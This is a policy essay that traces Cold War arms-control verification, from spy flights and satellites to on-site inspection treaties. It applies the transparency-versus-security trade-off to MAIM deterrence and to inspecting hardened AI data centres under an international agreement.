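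### From centrifuges to data centres

The United States and China are at the advanced end of Braut-Hegghammer's scale. Both have thousands of AI researchers who would keep their knowledge after an attack, and both could rebuild, although China would find it harder to replace the best chips. If her hypothesis holds for AI, sabotage by either country would delay the other less than it delayed weaker countries, and would be more likely to make the victim increase its efforts.

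A short delay could still matter more in AI than in a nuclear programme. Enrichment plants take years to build, so losing a few months rarely changed much. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States, and on that estimate a six-month delay to American projects would have been enough to close the gap. But damage to an AI project may also be easier to undo. A sudden blackout can shatter a centrifuge, whereas a training run that loses power can usually resume from the last saved copy of the model. To cause a six-month delay, a saboteur would probably have to destroy chips or equipment that is slow to replace, or corrupt the model without anyone noticing.

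An AI project is also harder to hide than Iraq's programme was. Saddam could let the world think that he had given up his nuclear ambitions after Osirak was destroyed, but no one would believe that a company with a gigawatt data centre had given up AI. A hardened American lab would be more like Fordow, a known site whose purpose Iran's enemies could only guess at. Because they couldn't see inside, they negotiated for access, and after the agreement collapsed they attacked the site with larger bombs.

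Uranium is much easier to account for than AI research. Inspectors can weigh it, and they know roughly how much a bomb requires. The IAEA can therefore state exactly how much Iranian material is missing, even though inspectors can't find it. An inspector would have no comparable quantity to measure when judging how close an AI lab is to an intelligence recursion.

The biggest difference between AI projects and nuclear programmes may be that private companies do most of the AI work, so outsiders can observe a good deal of it. Iraq's effort before 1981 was also fairly open, with French technicians on site, and Braut-Hegghammer called it "directionless and disorganized" in an article quoted by USC Dornsife. The Israeli raid helped turn it into a secret state programme with many times the staff. A serious attack on an American AI company could similarly give Washington a reason to take over the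 research and put it under military security. The attacker would then face a better-funded project and have fewer ways to monitor it.

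## How did nuclear rivals move from spying to agreed inspection?

Israel could bomb an Iraqi reactor without risking its own destruction, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not safely attack each other's nuclear forces, so they spied on them instead. In 1955 the Soviet Union refused an American offer to let each country photograph the other from the air. Inspections of Soviet missile bases did not begin until 1988.

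### Cameras without permission

American diplomats first proposed inspections in 1946, as part of a plan for an international authority that would control atomic energy and send inspectors to every country. The Soviet government wouldn't accept this while the United States kept its bombs. In May 1955 the Soviets suggested posting observers at ports, railway junctions and airfields to warn of a surprise attack, but they still wouldn't let foreigners look around freely.

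Two months later, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The proposal became known as Open Skies. Khrushchev dismissed it as espionage. The Soviet Union would have gained less from the exchange, because its agents could already learn a great deal about American bases from published maps and newspapers. Its secrecy also hid the fact that it had far fewer long-range bombers than many Americans feared.

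Eisenhower had the photographs taken anyway. From July 1956, the CIA flew U-2 aircraft across the Soviet Union at about 70,000 feet, too high for Soviet fighters to reach. The Soviet government tracked the flights on radar but protested in private, because a public protest would have meant admitting that it couldn't stop them. On 1 May 1960, after about two dozen flights, a Soviet missile brought down the U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later, and Eisenhower ended the flights over Soviet territory.

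The interruption ended in less than four months, when the United States recovered the first film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite in August 1960. That film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961, American analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, although earlier forecasts had run into the hundreds. Better spying made the Soviet Union look less dangerous, and supporters of MAIM hope it can do the same for rival AI projects.

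In 1962 Soviet diplomats at the United Nations called for a ban on spying from space. They dropped the demand the following year, after Soviet satellites had begun photographing the United States. The Soviet government had come to tolerate American satellites because it couldn't easily stop them and benefited from its own.

The first nuclear agreements covered only what each country could check from outside the other's territory. In 1963 the two governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where distant sensors could detect them. They left out underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on how many inspections a ban on those would need, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

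### Treaties built around satellites

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Both agreements allowed each country to check compliance by "national technical means", which meant satellites, radars and listening stations operating from outside the other's territory. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or use deliberate concealment that would prevent these checks.

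The ban on concealment had limits. The interim agreement didn't require either country to change its existing practices for building and overhauling weapons, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could continue to do so. The agreements also didn't specify which activities counted as obstruction.

In *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*, Glaser (2020) quotes the physicist Allan Krass, who found it ironic that techniques developed for planning a war had made these limits possible without inspectors. Spying was the verification system, not just a stopgap until the two countries could agree on something better.

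But satellites also restricted what the two governments could agree to limit. Governments can count missile silos and submarines in satellite photos, but the photos don't show how many missiles are in storage or how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), this was partly why the 1972 limits applied to launchers instead of missiles or warheads. Both countries then fitted more warheads to the missiles they already had, which the agreement allowed.

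### The dispute over missile telemetry

During a test flight, a missile broadcasts measurements to engineers on the ground. This telemetry reveals how much the missile weighs, how long its engines burn and how often it manoeuvres to release a mock warhead. Foreign listening stations can record the broadcast, and analysts can use it to work out how many warheads the missile might carry.

This became important in SALT II, a 1979 treaty that limited the number of missiles and restricted changes to their design. The treaty banned each country from deliberately denying telemetry to the other when doing so would impede verification. But it didn't specify which measurements verification required, so the country conducting the test decided what it could encrypt. The Soviet Union encrypted much of its telemetry, and in 1984 the Reagan administration accused it of breaking the rule. The United States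 had also lost its listening posts in northern Iran in the 1979 revolution, which made the signals harder to collect.

SALT II never came into force. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 settled the dispute by requiring both countries to broadcast all the measurements from almost every missile test, without encryption or jamming. They also had to hand over tapes of the data and the information needed to interpret them. The Soviet government was then giving American analysts data they had previously tried to intercept.

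Russia resisted a similar rule when it negotiated New START in 2010. It was developing new missiles, while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones, so the rule would have made Russia reveal more. The two sides compromised by agreeing to exchange telemetry data on up to five tests a year. Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, said the United States didn't need the data to verify the treaty, because New START no longer limited the qualities that telemetry measured.

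### Gorbachev admits the inspectors

The first breakthrough covered conventional forces. In Stockholm in September 1986, 35 countries agreed to announce large military exercises in Europe in advance and to allow ground and air inspections at short notice. A country could not refuse an inspection unless it had already accepted three that year. In August 1987, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

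The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed in December 1987. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The most important Soviet missile it covered was the SS-20, which travelled on a large truck and could be hidden in forests.

The Soviet Union accepted inspectors after its government changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. The difficulty of tracking its mobile missiles by satellite doesn't explain the shift, because it had begun deploying the mobile SS-20 in 1976 and continued to refuse inspections of its missile bases for the next decade. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, report that most experts think relations improved before the new approach to negotiations, and that the treaties were a result of this improvement.

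The change came partly because the Soviet economy was stagnating and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons. He also stood to gain from the treaty because it would remove the intermediate-range missiles, including the Pershing II, that the United States had started deploying in Western Europe in late 1983.

Suspicion of the Soviet Union led American officials to demand more inspections. In the 1970s they had considered a treaty verifiable if they could detect a militarily important violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration wanted to catch smaller violations too, because it thought the Soviet Union would cheat even when there was little military benefit. But once the Soviet government became willing to accept intrusive inspections, American officials had to consider Soviet inspectors visiting American weapons plants, and they withdrew a demand for inspections anywhere at any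 time.

### What INF inspectors could see

The inspections began on 1 July 1988. In the first 60 days, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists. These first inspections established how many missiles each country had and where they were. Teams then watched the missiles being cut up, burned or blown apart. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

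Each government could also inspect declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. These quotas allowed each side at most 185 visits over 13 years.

Inspectors were also stationed permanently outside one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. They could patrol the fence and examine large vehicles as they left, but they couldn't enter the production halls. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. Soviet inspectors stopped only those big enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II, and checked them with a tape measure and a measuring rod. The limits were initially 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter.

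Votkinsk was harder to monitor because it still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Americans wanted to scan railcars to make sure no SS-20 was leaving in disguise. After a year they had installed traffic gates, cameras and infrared sensors, but the Federation of American Scientists reports that the scanner still wasn't working. The US government didn't consider the monitoring fully operational without it.

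Each government treated the other's inspectors as a security risk. The Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit* reported that counterintelligence officers would be among the Americans escorting Soviet teams. At Magna, the Americans provided transport and escorts whenever Soviet inspectors attended local events, and didn't allow the inspectors to visit private homes.

Much of the verification still relied on satellites. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the shelters at a base for permitted mobile missiles and display the launchers. The United States could then photograph them by satellite to check that no banned missiles were there. The treaty made this spying more effective because the United States knew when and where to look.

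### Counting missiles that move

START was harder to verify than the INF Treaty because it limited long-range missiles rather than banning them. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, so a single working one would have proved a violation once the deadline for destroying them had passed. An inspector who saw a mobile missile under START had to determine whether it was one of the permitted missiles or an extra one.

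American satellites had watched the factories, but not continuously, and traffic at the plants was too heavy for analysts to tell which vehicles were carrying missiles covered by the treaty. Their estimates of how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built were therefore uncertain. Some American officials feared that the Soviets could hide spare missiles and load them onto launchers during a war.

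START required each mobile missile to be tracked from the factory to its destruction. Inspectors counted missiles at the factory gate and recorded their serial numbers. A country had to give at least 24 hours' notice before moving one to another site. After launchers dispersed into the countryside for an exercise, inspectors could visit the base to check that the missiles that returned were the ones that belonged there. The treaty also limited stored mobile missiles to 250 on each side. With a determined effort, the Soviet Union might still have hidden some missiles, but mixing them with the declared force would have been much riskier.

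The United States had no mobile long-range missiles. To persuade the Soviet government to accept monitoring at Votkinsk, it classified its silo-based Peacekeeper missile as mobile, which gave Soviet inspectors an American plant to monitor in return.

The table compares the rules in the main treaties.

| | INF (1987) | START (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections a year | 20, later 15 and then 10 | 28 | 18 |
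| Inspectors at factory gates | Yes | Yes, for mobile missiles | No, but 48 hours' notice before a new missile leaves |
| Sharing of telemetry | No rule | Almost all tests | Up to five tests a year |
| Counting of warheads | Not needed, since all the missiles had to go | Check that a missile carries no more than its type's assigned number | Check the actual number on a chosen missile |

Satellites also couldn't count the warheads on a missile. Under New START, inspectors chose a missile at short notice and counted its re-entry vehicles, the cones that each protect one warhead on its return through the atmosphere. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, as long as the number remained clear.

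START's inspections were meant to confirm what the countries had already learned from satellites or declared to each other. But inspectors also picked up useful information about weapons and procedures that the treaty didn't limit. This helped prevent misunderstandings, but it also shows why a host would be wary of letting inspectors in.

The United States wanted inspectors at factory gates because satellites couldn't count mobile missiles. The Soviet Union agreed because Gorbachev wanted a deal. The difficulty of counting missiles therefore explains how the inspections were designed better than it explains when they began.

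### When friends stop checking

Better relations did not always lead to more inspections. In 2002, when relations were good, the United States and Russia signed a treaty to cut their deployed warheads to no more than 2,200 each, but it included no verification rules. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, told the Senate that neither country had an interest in cheating. START's inspections continued, but they weren't designed to count warheads in the way the new treaty required.

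New START's verification system was also simpler than START's, partly to save money. The United States had been counting Russian missiles for 15 years, and Russia was building only six or seven new long-range missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. American monitors left Votkinsk in December 2009. One had called the work monotonous because months could pass without a missile to inspect.

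The two governments inspected each other most extensively when they were friendly enough to allow it but still suspicious enough to want it. When inspections don't happen, a rival may be refusing them out of hostility, or a government may feel safe enough not to ask for them.

Goodwill also affected how strictly governments applied the rules. START banned adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested what was essentially its single-warhead Topol-M carrying several warheads, and called it a new missile, the RS-24. This could have allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of extra warheads, but the United States chose not to turn the matter into a dispute. Podvig and Woolf recount that the two governments agreed to tell the missiles apart by a red-painted box on the RS-24's container.

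They had no such success with the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile that the United States accused of breaking the INF Treaty. The treaty's inspections had ended in May 2001, which left only national technical means. American intelligence concluded that Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then put it on mobile ones. Washington made the accusation public in 2014, but didn't name the missile until late 2017. It shared its evidence with some NATO allies, but never with Russia or the public.

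Russia denied violating the INF Treaty, and the treaty ended in August 2019. American intelligence seems to have found the violation without any inspections under the treaty. But a government that has learned something by spying may be unable to prove it to its rival without revealing how it found out. The dispute over the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk went better because the radar's location was easy to see, and because the Soviet government let three members of the US Congress visit in 1987. They found that the radar faced the wrong way to be legal but was poorly suited to guiding missile defences.

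### Open Skies after 37 years

In 1989 President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's proposal, and in March 1992 members of NATO and the former Soviet bloc signed the Open Skies Treaty. It came into force in 2002 and eventually had 34 members. Each could make up to a set number of unarmed flights over the others' territory and take photographs.

By then both superpowers had excellent satellites, so they gained little secret information from the flights, though smaller countries without satellites gained more. The rules limited cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, let the host's officials inspect the aircraft and travel on board, and let any member buy copies of the pictures. Governments could therefore discuss the photographs openly as evidence, unlike secret satellite images.

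Members of the Open Skies Treaty carried out more than 1,500 flights. The United States withdrew in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights over some areas, and Russia left the following year. Khrushchev had rejected the idea of such flights when aerial photographs would have revealed a great deal, but his successors accepted it when they had much less left to hide.

### New START without inspectors

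New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the drop from START's 28 did not weaken inspection, because one visit to a base could collect information that had previously taken two. There were also only 35 Russian sites to cover, instead of 70 in four former Soviet countries. The Center quoted Admiral Mullen, then the highest-ranking American officer, as saying there were almost twice as many inspections per site. That is true only if each visit to a base counts as two inspections, and the increase was about 29% if it counts as one.

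Critics wanted stronger measures. In *Verification After the New START Treaty*, Smith (2020) favoured building on older rules such as factory-gate monitoring and a complete exchange of telemetry.

Both countries used almost their full inspection quotas. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications by February 2023. No inspections took place after March 2020, so the 328 took place over about nine years, or about 36 a year.

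The United States and Russia jointly paused inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt. It said visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States, but the United States denied this. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty. Russia stopped sending data but promised to stay within the treaty's limits, and the United States later withheld its own data in response.

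The limits largely held without the inspections. The State Department continued to report that Russia had not gone far above them, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this assessment came from national technical means. American intelligence could apparently estimate the number of deployed warheads fairly well without opening a missile, though it also had nearly three decades of inspection records to draw on.

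New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons without treaty limits for the first time since 1972. The treaty's ban on interfering with monitoring satellites also lapsed. When the Senate was considering New START, Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a think tank, warned that abandoning the treaty would weaken the legal protection for such satellites.

The remaining restraint is mostly informal. Russia had offered to observe New START's limits for another year without verification, but the United States didn't formally reply. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would respect the limits as long as it saw the United States doing so, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. President Trump called for a new treaty instead, Sasipornkarn (2026) reported in *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed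 to replace New START*. Each country can check the other's restraint only with its own intelligence.

Negotiations still hadn't begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement set out no steps towards limits. But Xi Jinping didn't repeat China's usual condition that the other two must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

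Seeing less of a rival has not been enough to bring inspectors back since 2020. Each government has relied on satellites and waited for the other to change its policies. They may feel less need for inspectors because their satellites are so good, so this period is an imperfect test of what happens when a state can hardly see its rival at all.

### Secrecy that worked

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better test. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted satellite monitoring of missiles and signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. The United States had already given up its programme and thought such weapons had little military value.

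The Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme instead. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian research and made medicines. Behind this cover, tens of thousands of people worked on weapons based on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Satellites could photograph the laboratories, but a plant for growing bacteria looks much the same from above whether it makes vaccines or weapons.

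An anthrax leak almost exposed the programme in April 1979, when spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this explanation plausible. American officials suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it, and their suspicion led to accusations rather than inspections.

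Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Britain and the United States then pressed Gorbachev in private. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts were evasive, but the visitors left convinced that the Soviet Union had been developing weapons. A Soviet team visited American sites that December.

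For about 15 years, secrecy about germ weapons had prevented inspection by hiding the need for it. A defector's information did more to get inspectors in than the concealment had. With mobile missiles, the United States knew they existed, where they were made and had a good idea of what they could do. It lacked a reliable count, so its negotiators had something precise to ask for. With germ weapons, they didn't know enough to say which buildings they needed to enter or what to look for inside.

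Access still depended on politics after Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the biological weapons programme in 1992. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to one another's sites, and they visited several civilian ones over the next two years. But the Russian armed forces resisted opening their biological laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s before any British or American inspector had entered one.

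## Why do states refuse inspections that would benefit both sides?

A government that is keeping its promises may still refuse inspectors, even though this makes it look as if it is cheating, because inspectors who come to count weapons at a base can also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it has prevented many agreements that would have left both sides better off.

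### Too little openness or too much

In their model, one state could arm, and another could respond by attacking it or by arming in turn. Both responses are expensive, so the two states would do better to agree that the first won't arm and to share what they save. The state that makes this promise decides whether to let inspectors in. It also decides whether to cheat, which costs money and may not succeed. If *t* is the chance that the other state catches it cheating, an agreement can last only if

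*t*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *t* ≤ *t*<sub>max</sub>

A state gains by cheating if the level of inspection is below *t*<sub>min</sub>. If the level is above *t*<sub>max</sub>, the inspectors' findings are so useful that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the agreement, and it can't credibly promise not to. When *t*<sub>min</sub> is higher than *t*<sub>max</sub>, no level of inspection satisfies both states.

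In a simplified example, a state gains 60 if it cheats successfully and loses 40 if it is caught. Cheating has no expected gain once the chance of detection reaches 60%, because 0.4 × 60 equals 0.6 × 40. Spies alone would detect cheating 30% of the time, so inspections have to add 30 percentage points. The monitoring state assigns a value of 40 to the agreement and 10 to an attack based only on what its spies know.

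Suppose an attack becomes worth 5 more for every 10 percentage points that inspectors add to the chance of detection, and is worth 25 when that chance is 60%. The agreement is safe, because inspections could raise the chance to 90% before an attack became tempting. If an attack instead becomes worth 15 more for every 10 points, it is worth 55 at 60%. The inspected state then can't safely allow more than a 50% chance of detection, which is less than the 60% the agreement needs, so there is no agreement.

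An agreement needs more monitoring if a state could arm quickly or gain a lot by arming. For example, a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance of power more under a ban. A state will accept less monitoring if it keeps other secrets in the places that inspectors need to visit.

Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, even for a weapon that could be built quickly and used decisively. With near-perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would gain nothing it couldn't have gained without the agreement, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. This is encouraging for AI, where a fast breakthrough is one of the main worries. But in their model, arming is only a cost, whereas a state that limits AI research also gives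 up commercial and scientific benefits.

### Saddam's palaces and Britain's bare cupboard

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. The United States was trying to bring him down, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites connected to his security.

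Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Debs and Monteiro argue that inspectors could never have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman disagree, because American-led investigators proved this at modest cost after the invasion. But the regime had fallen by then, so inspections could no longer endanger it.

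Hendrycks and Khoja would draw a similar inference from a hardened AI project that stayed closed to outsiders, though the inference was wrong in Iraq's case.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see the work. They reached no agreement on air forces, partly because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections could have helped, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain refused them. Its military stocks were dangerously low, and ministers feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise of help against Germany if it learned about the "bareness of the cupboard". A lab with poor security might also refuse inspectors to hide its weakness.

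Coe and Vaynman argue that the INF Treaty became possible once both superpowers judged that a narrower kind of inspection was safe. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. But they reached this view under Gorbachev, who wanted a treaty for other reasons too, which makes this evidence from the Cold War harder to interpret.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* objects more generally that the problem of proving compliance matters only once rivals are open to a deal. Vaynman's later work also gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

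Politics also affects how much monitoring a government considers enough. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. *t*<sub>min</sub> can therefore rise when opponents of an agreement insist on ruling out every imaginable way to cheat.

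### The dead zone

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rate 24 military technologies on two variables. One is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology, which affects how much inspectors learn about things the agreement doesn't cover.

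| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology, spacecraft since about 1970: the "dead zone" |

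Nuclear inspections are tolerable because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But they also saw that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

In the dead zone, inspectors have to look closely, and they learn too much when they do. The only arms control agreement that Vaynman and Volpe find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. This is limited evidence, because the dead zone contains only five cases and Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies on their own. The history of space weapons is more persuasive, because the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s, the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections,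 since few kinds of satellite existed and their purposes were fairly clear. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, and the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites.

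Long-range missiles, by contrast, became easier to distinguish from civilian rockets. In the early 1960s, they resembled space rockets and used similar launch pads. Both superpowers then put missiles in underground silos to protect them, which also made them easy to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe think this did more than better satellites to make the 1972 limits possible, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites. If the silos mattered, protecting the missiles also made them easier to monitor, although nobody had built the silos for that purpose.

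### A cartel for military AI

In a 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone, where inspections thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal too many secrets. Inspectors checking whether an army was using a model might have to examine the model's algorithms, its training data and how its owners used it, which would reveal a great deal about the army and the company. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA.

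One proposal is to regulate how armed forces build AI into weapons rather than AI itself. Its proponents expect AI to make weapons harder to recognise, since an autonomous warship needs no cabins or life support and a farm drone could become a military scout with few changes. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel". Members would put cryptographic marks in military AI systems, run them on separate hardware or isolated networks, and make their reasoning easier to audit than a civilian model's. They would supply military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, already sets similar conditions.

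Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments are major customers and companies that stayed out could lose markets. American chemical companies took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year.

A state could cheat by leaving the mark off its military systems, so the cartel would still need a way to find unmarked ones. The cartel also addresses a different danger from the one behind MAIM. An intelligence recursion could begin in a civilian lab with no military customers, and rivals would be just as frightened. Vaynman and Volpe say in a footnote that the cartel could work only if reaching AGI first gave no state a massive advantage and any secret lead was short. Supporters of MAIM worry about a race in which neither condition holds.

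### What could an inspector carry away from an AI lab?

Daley is somewhat more hopeful about monitoring the chips used for frontier AI, which he places between missiles and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of chips is a large industrial site, but it may serve customers, researchers, spies and soldiers at once.

An agreement on AI development would have to separate permitted research from forbidden research, whether or not the research was military. Inspectors could count the chips at a site without learning much about the work there. To measure a training run, they might need to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. To confirm that AI systems weren't designing their successors, they would probably have to study code and experiment records. Inspectors would therefore need to see more of a lab's work to check for the activities that rivals fear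 most.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists weights, algorithms, and training and user data among the industry's sensitive information. An inspector could also learn how to break into or damage the lab. The last column of the table gives rough judgements about how hardening changes each risk.

| What the inspector learns | What a rival could do with it | Effect of hardening |
|---|---|---|
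| Model weights | Run the finished model | Much less risk, since limits on outgoing data also stop inspectors |
| Algorithmic secrets | Train a similar model | Still a risk if inspectors read code, and a bigger prize if spies can no longer get it |
| Security layout | Plan a later break-in | More to reveal, especially if the defences depend on secrecy |
| Sabotage targets | Hit cooling, power or a key supplier | Less risk with spare equipment, more if the lab moves everything to one site |
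| Spare capacity and military work | Judge how fast the state could expand its AI | Little change |

Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily help. Daley warns that even a series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could reveal how often a lab runs experiments, and that a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. The inspected state would then offer less data, which would leave more doubt about compliance and lead the other side to demand more access. Harack (2026) is more optimistic in *AI Verification* that new tools can check compliance without exposing secrets.

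Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that would report only whether a state was complying. Third parties may also need fewer people on site. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, finds that they use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. But both sides would have to trust the third party to keep spies out, which the UN inspectors in Iraq apparently failed to do.

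### Which secrets can a state afford to reveal?

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, study military capabilities that may stop working once an enemy understands them. In the 1960s, the United States could track Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret because the Soviet Union could have made the submarines quieter. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the United States took years to recover even part of the ability.

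A capability that nobody knows about can't deter anyone, but revealing it may make it useless. Green and Long would conceal a capability that is hard to replace and easy to counter, and reveal one that has substitutes and that the adversary would be slow to counter. In 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist changing their procedures. In their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long argue that long peacetime rivalries give states more reason to reveal such secrets than most scholars had thought. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works.

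AI companies already do something similar, though for commercial reasons. They publicise their data centres and their models' test scores, but not the training methods that a competitor could copy.

Green and Long's reasoning is a problem for MAIM, whose supporters prefer cyberattacks to missiles. A lab can fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, so a rival that proves it can sabotage the lab risks losing that ability. The rival could hint at its access by quoting a stolen document, but the lab would then start looking for the leak. A missile threat is easier to believe because everyone knows the missiles exist.

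### Does hardening leave more or less room for inspectors?

In the numerical example, hardening has two opposite effects. Suppose every 10 points of detection that inspectors add make an attack worth 10 more. With ordinary security, inspections have to add 30 points of detection. An attack is then worth 40, the same as the agreement, so the agreement is only just possible.

Now suppose the lab shuts out most spies, so that spying would catch cheating only 10% of the time and an attack based on what the spies learn is worth nothing. Inspections then have to add 50 percentage points. If each 10 points of detection from inspections still gives an attacker information worth 10, an attack is worth 50 and the agreement fails. The agreement survives only if hardening the lab also reduces that 10 to 8 or less.

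Hardening therefore makes inspections easier to accept if it protects the lab even from people who have seen inside. A physical limit on outgoing data and a spare cooling plant at another site both work even if an attacker knows about them, but decoys and secret locations stop working once inspectors have seen the real sites. If the United States followed Mazarr's advice to hide parts of its AI industry, it would have more to lose from inspections than if it relied on strong defences at known sites.

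*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests confining a model's weights to a few secure sites, which would give inspectors fewer places to visit. But Katzke and Futerman warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that extreme centralisation would make a project more vulnerable to a single military attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to keep inspectors out, as Saddam did, unless it has first made its project hard to damage. MAIM's supporters discourage some of the protective measures that could make inspections safe to accept.

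## Can a hardened lab be inspected without exposing its secrets?

Coe and Vaynman found that rivals could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying. Several research groups are designing inspections of AI data centres that come close to this. Inspectors would learn whether a site had followed the rules, while the model weights, code and customer data stayed with their owner. This looks achievable within a few years for large data centres that a state has declared, but nobody has yet built and tested a complete system.

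*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 survey by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that a data centre did the work its owner declared, that this work followed the rules, that the site did no other work, and that the state has no undeclared data centres.

An agreement between the United States and China could allow an American data centre with 100,000 chips to run approved models for customers, but bar it from training new models or automating AI research.

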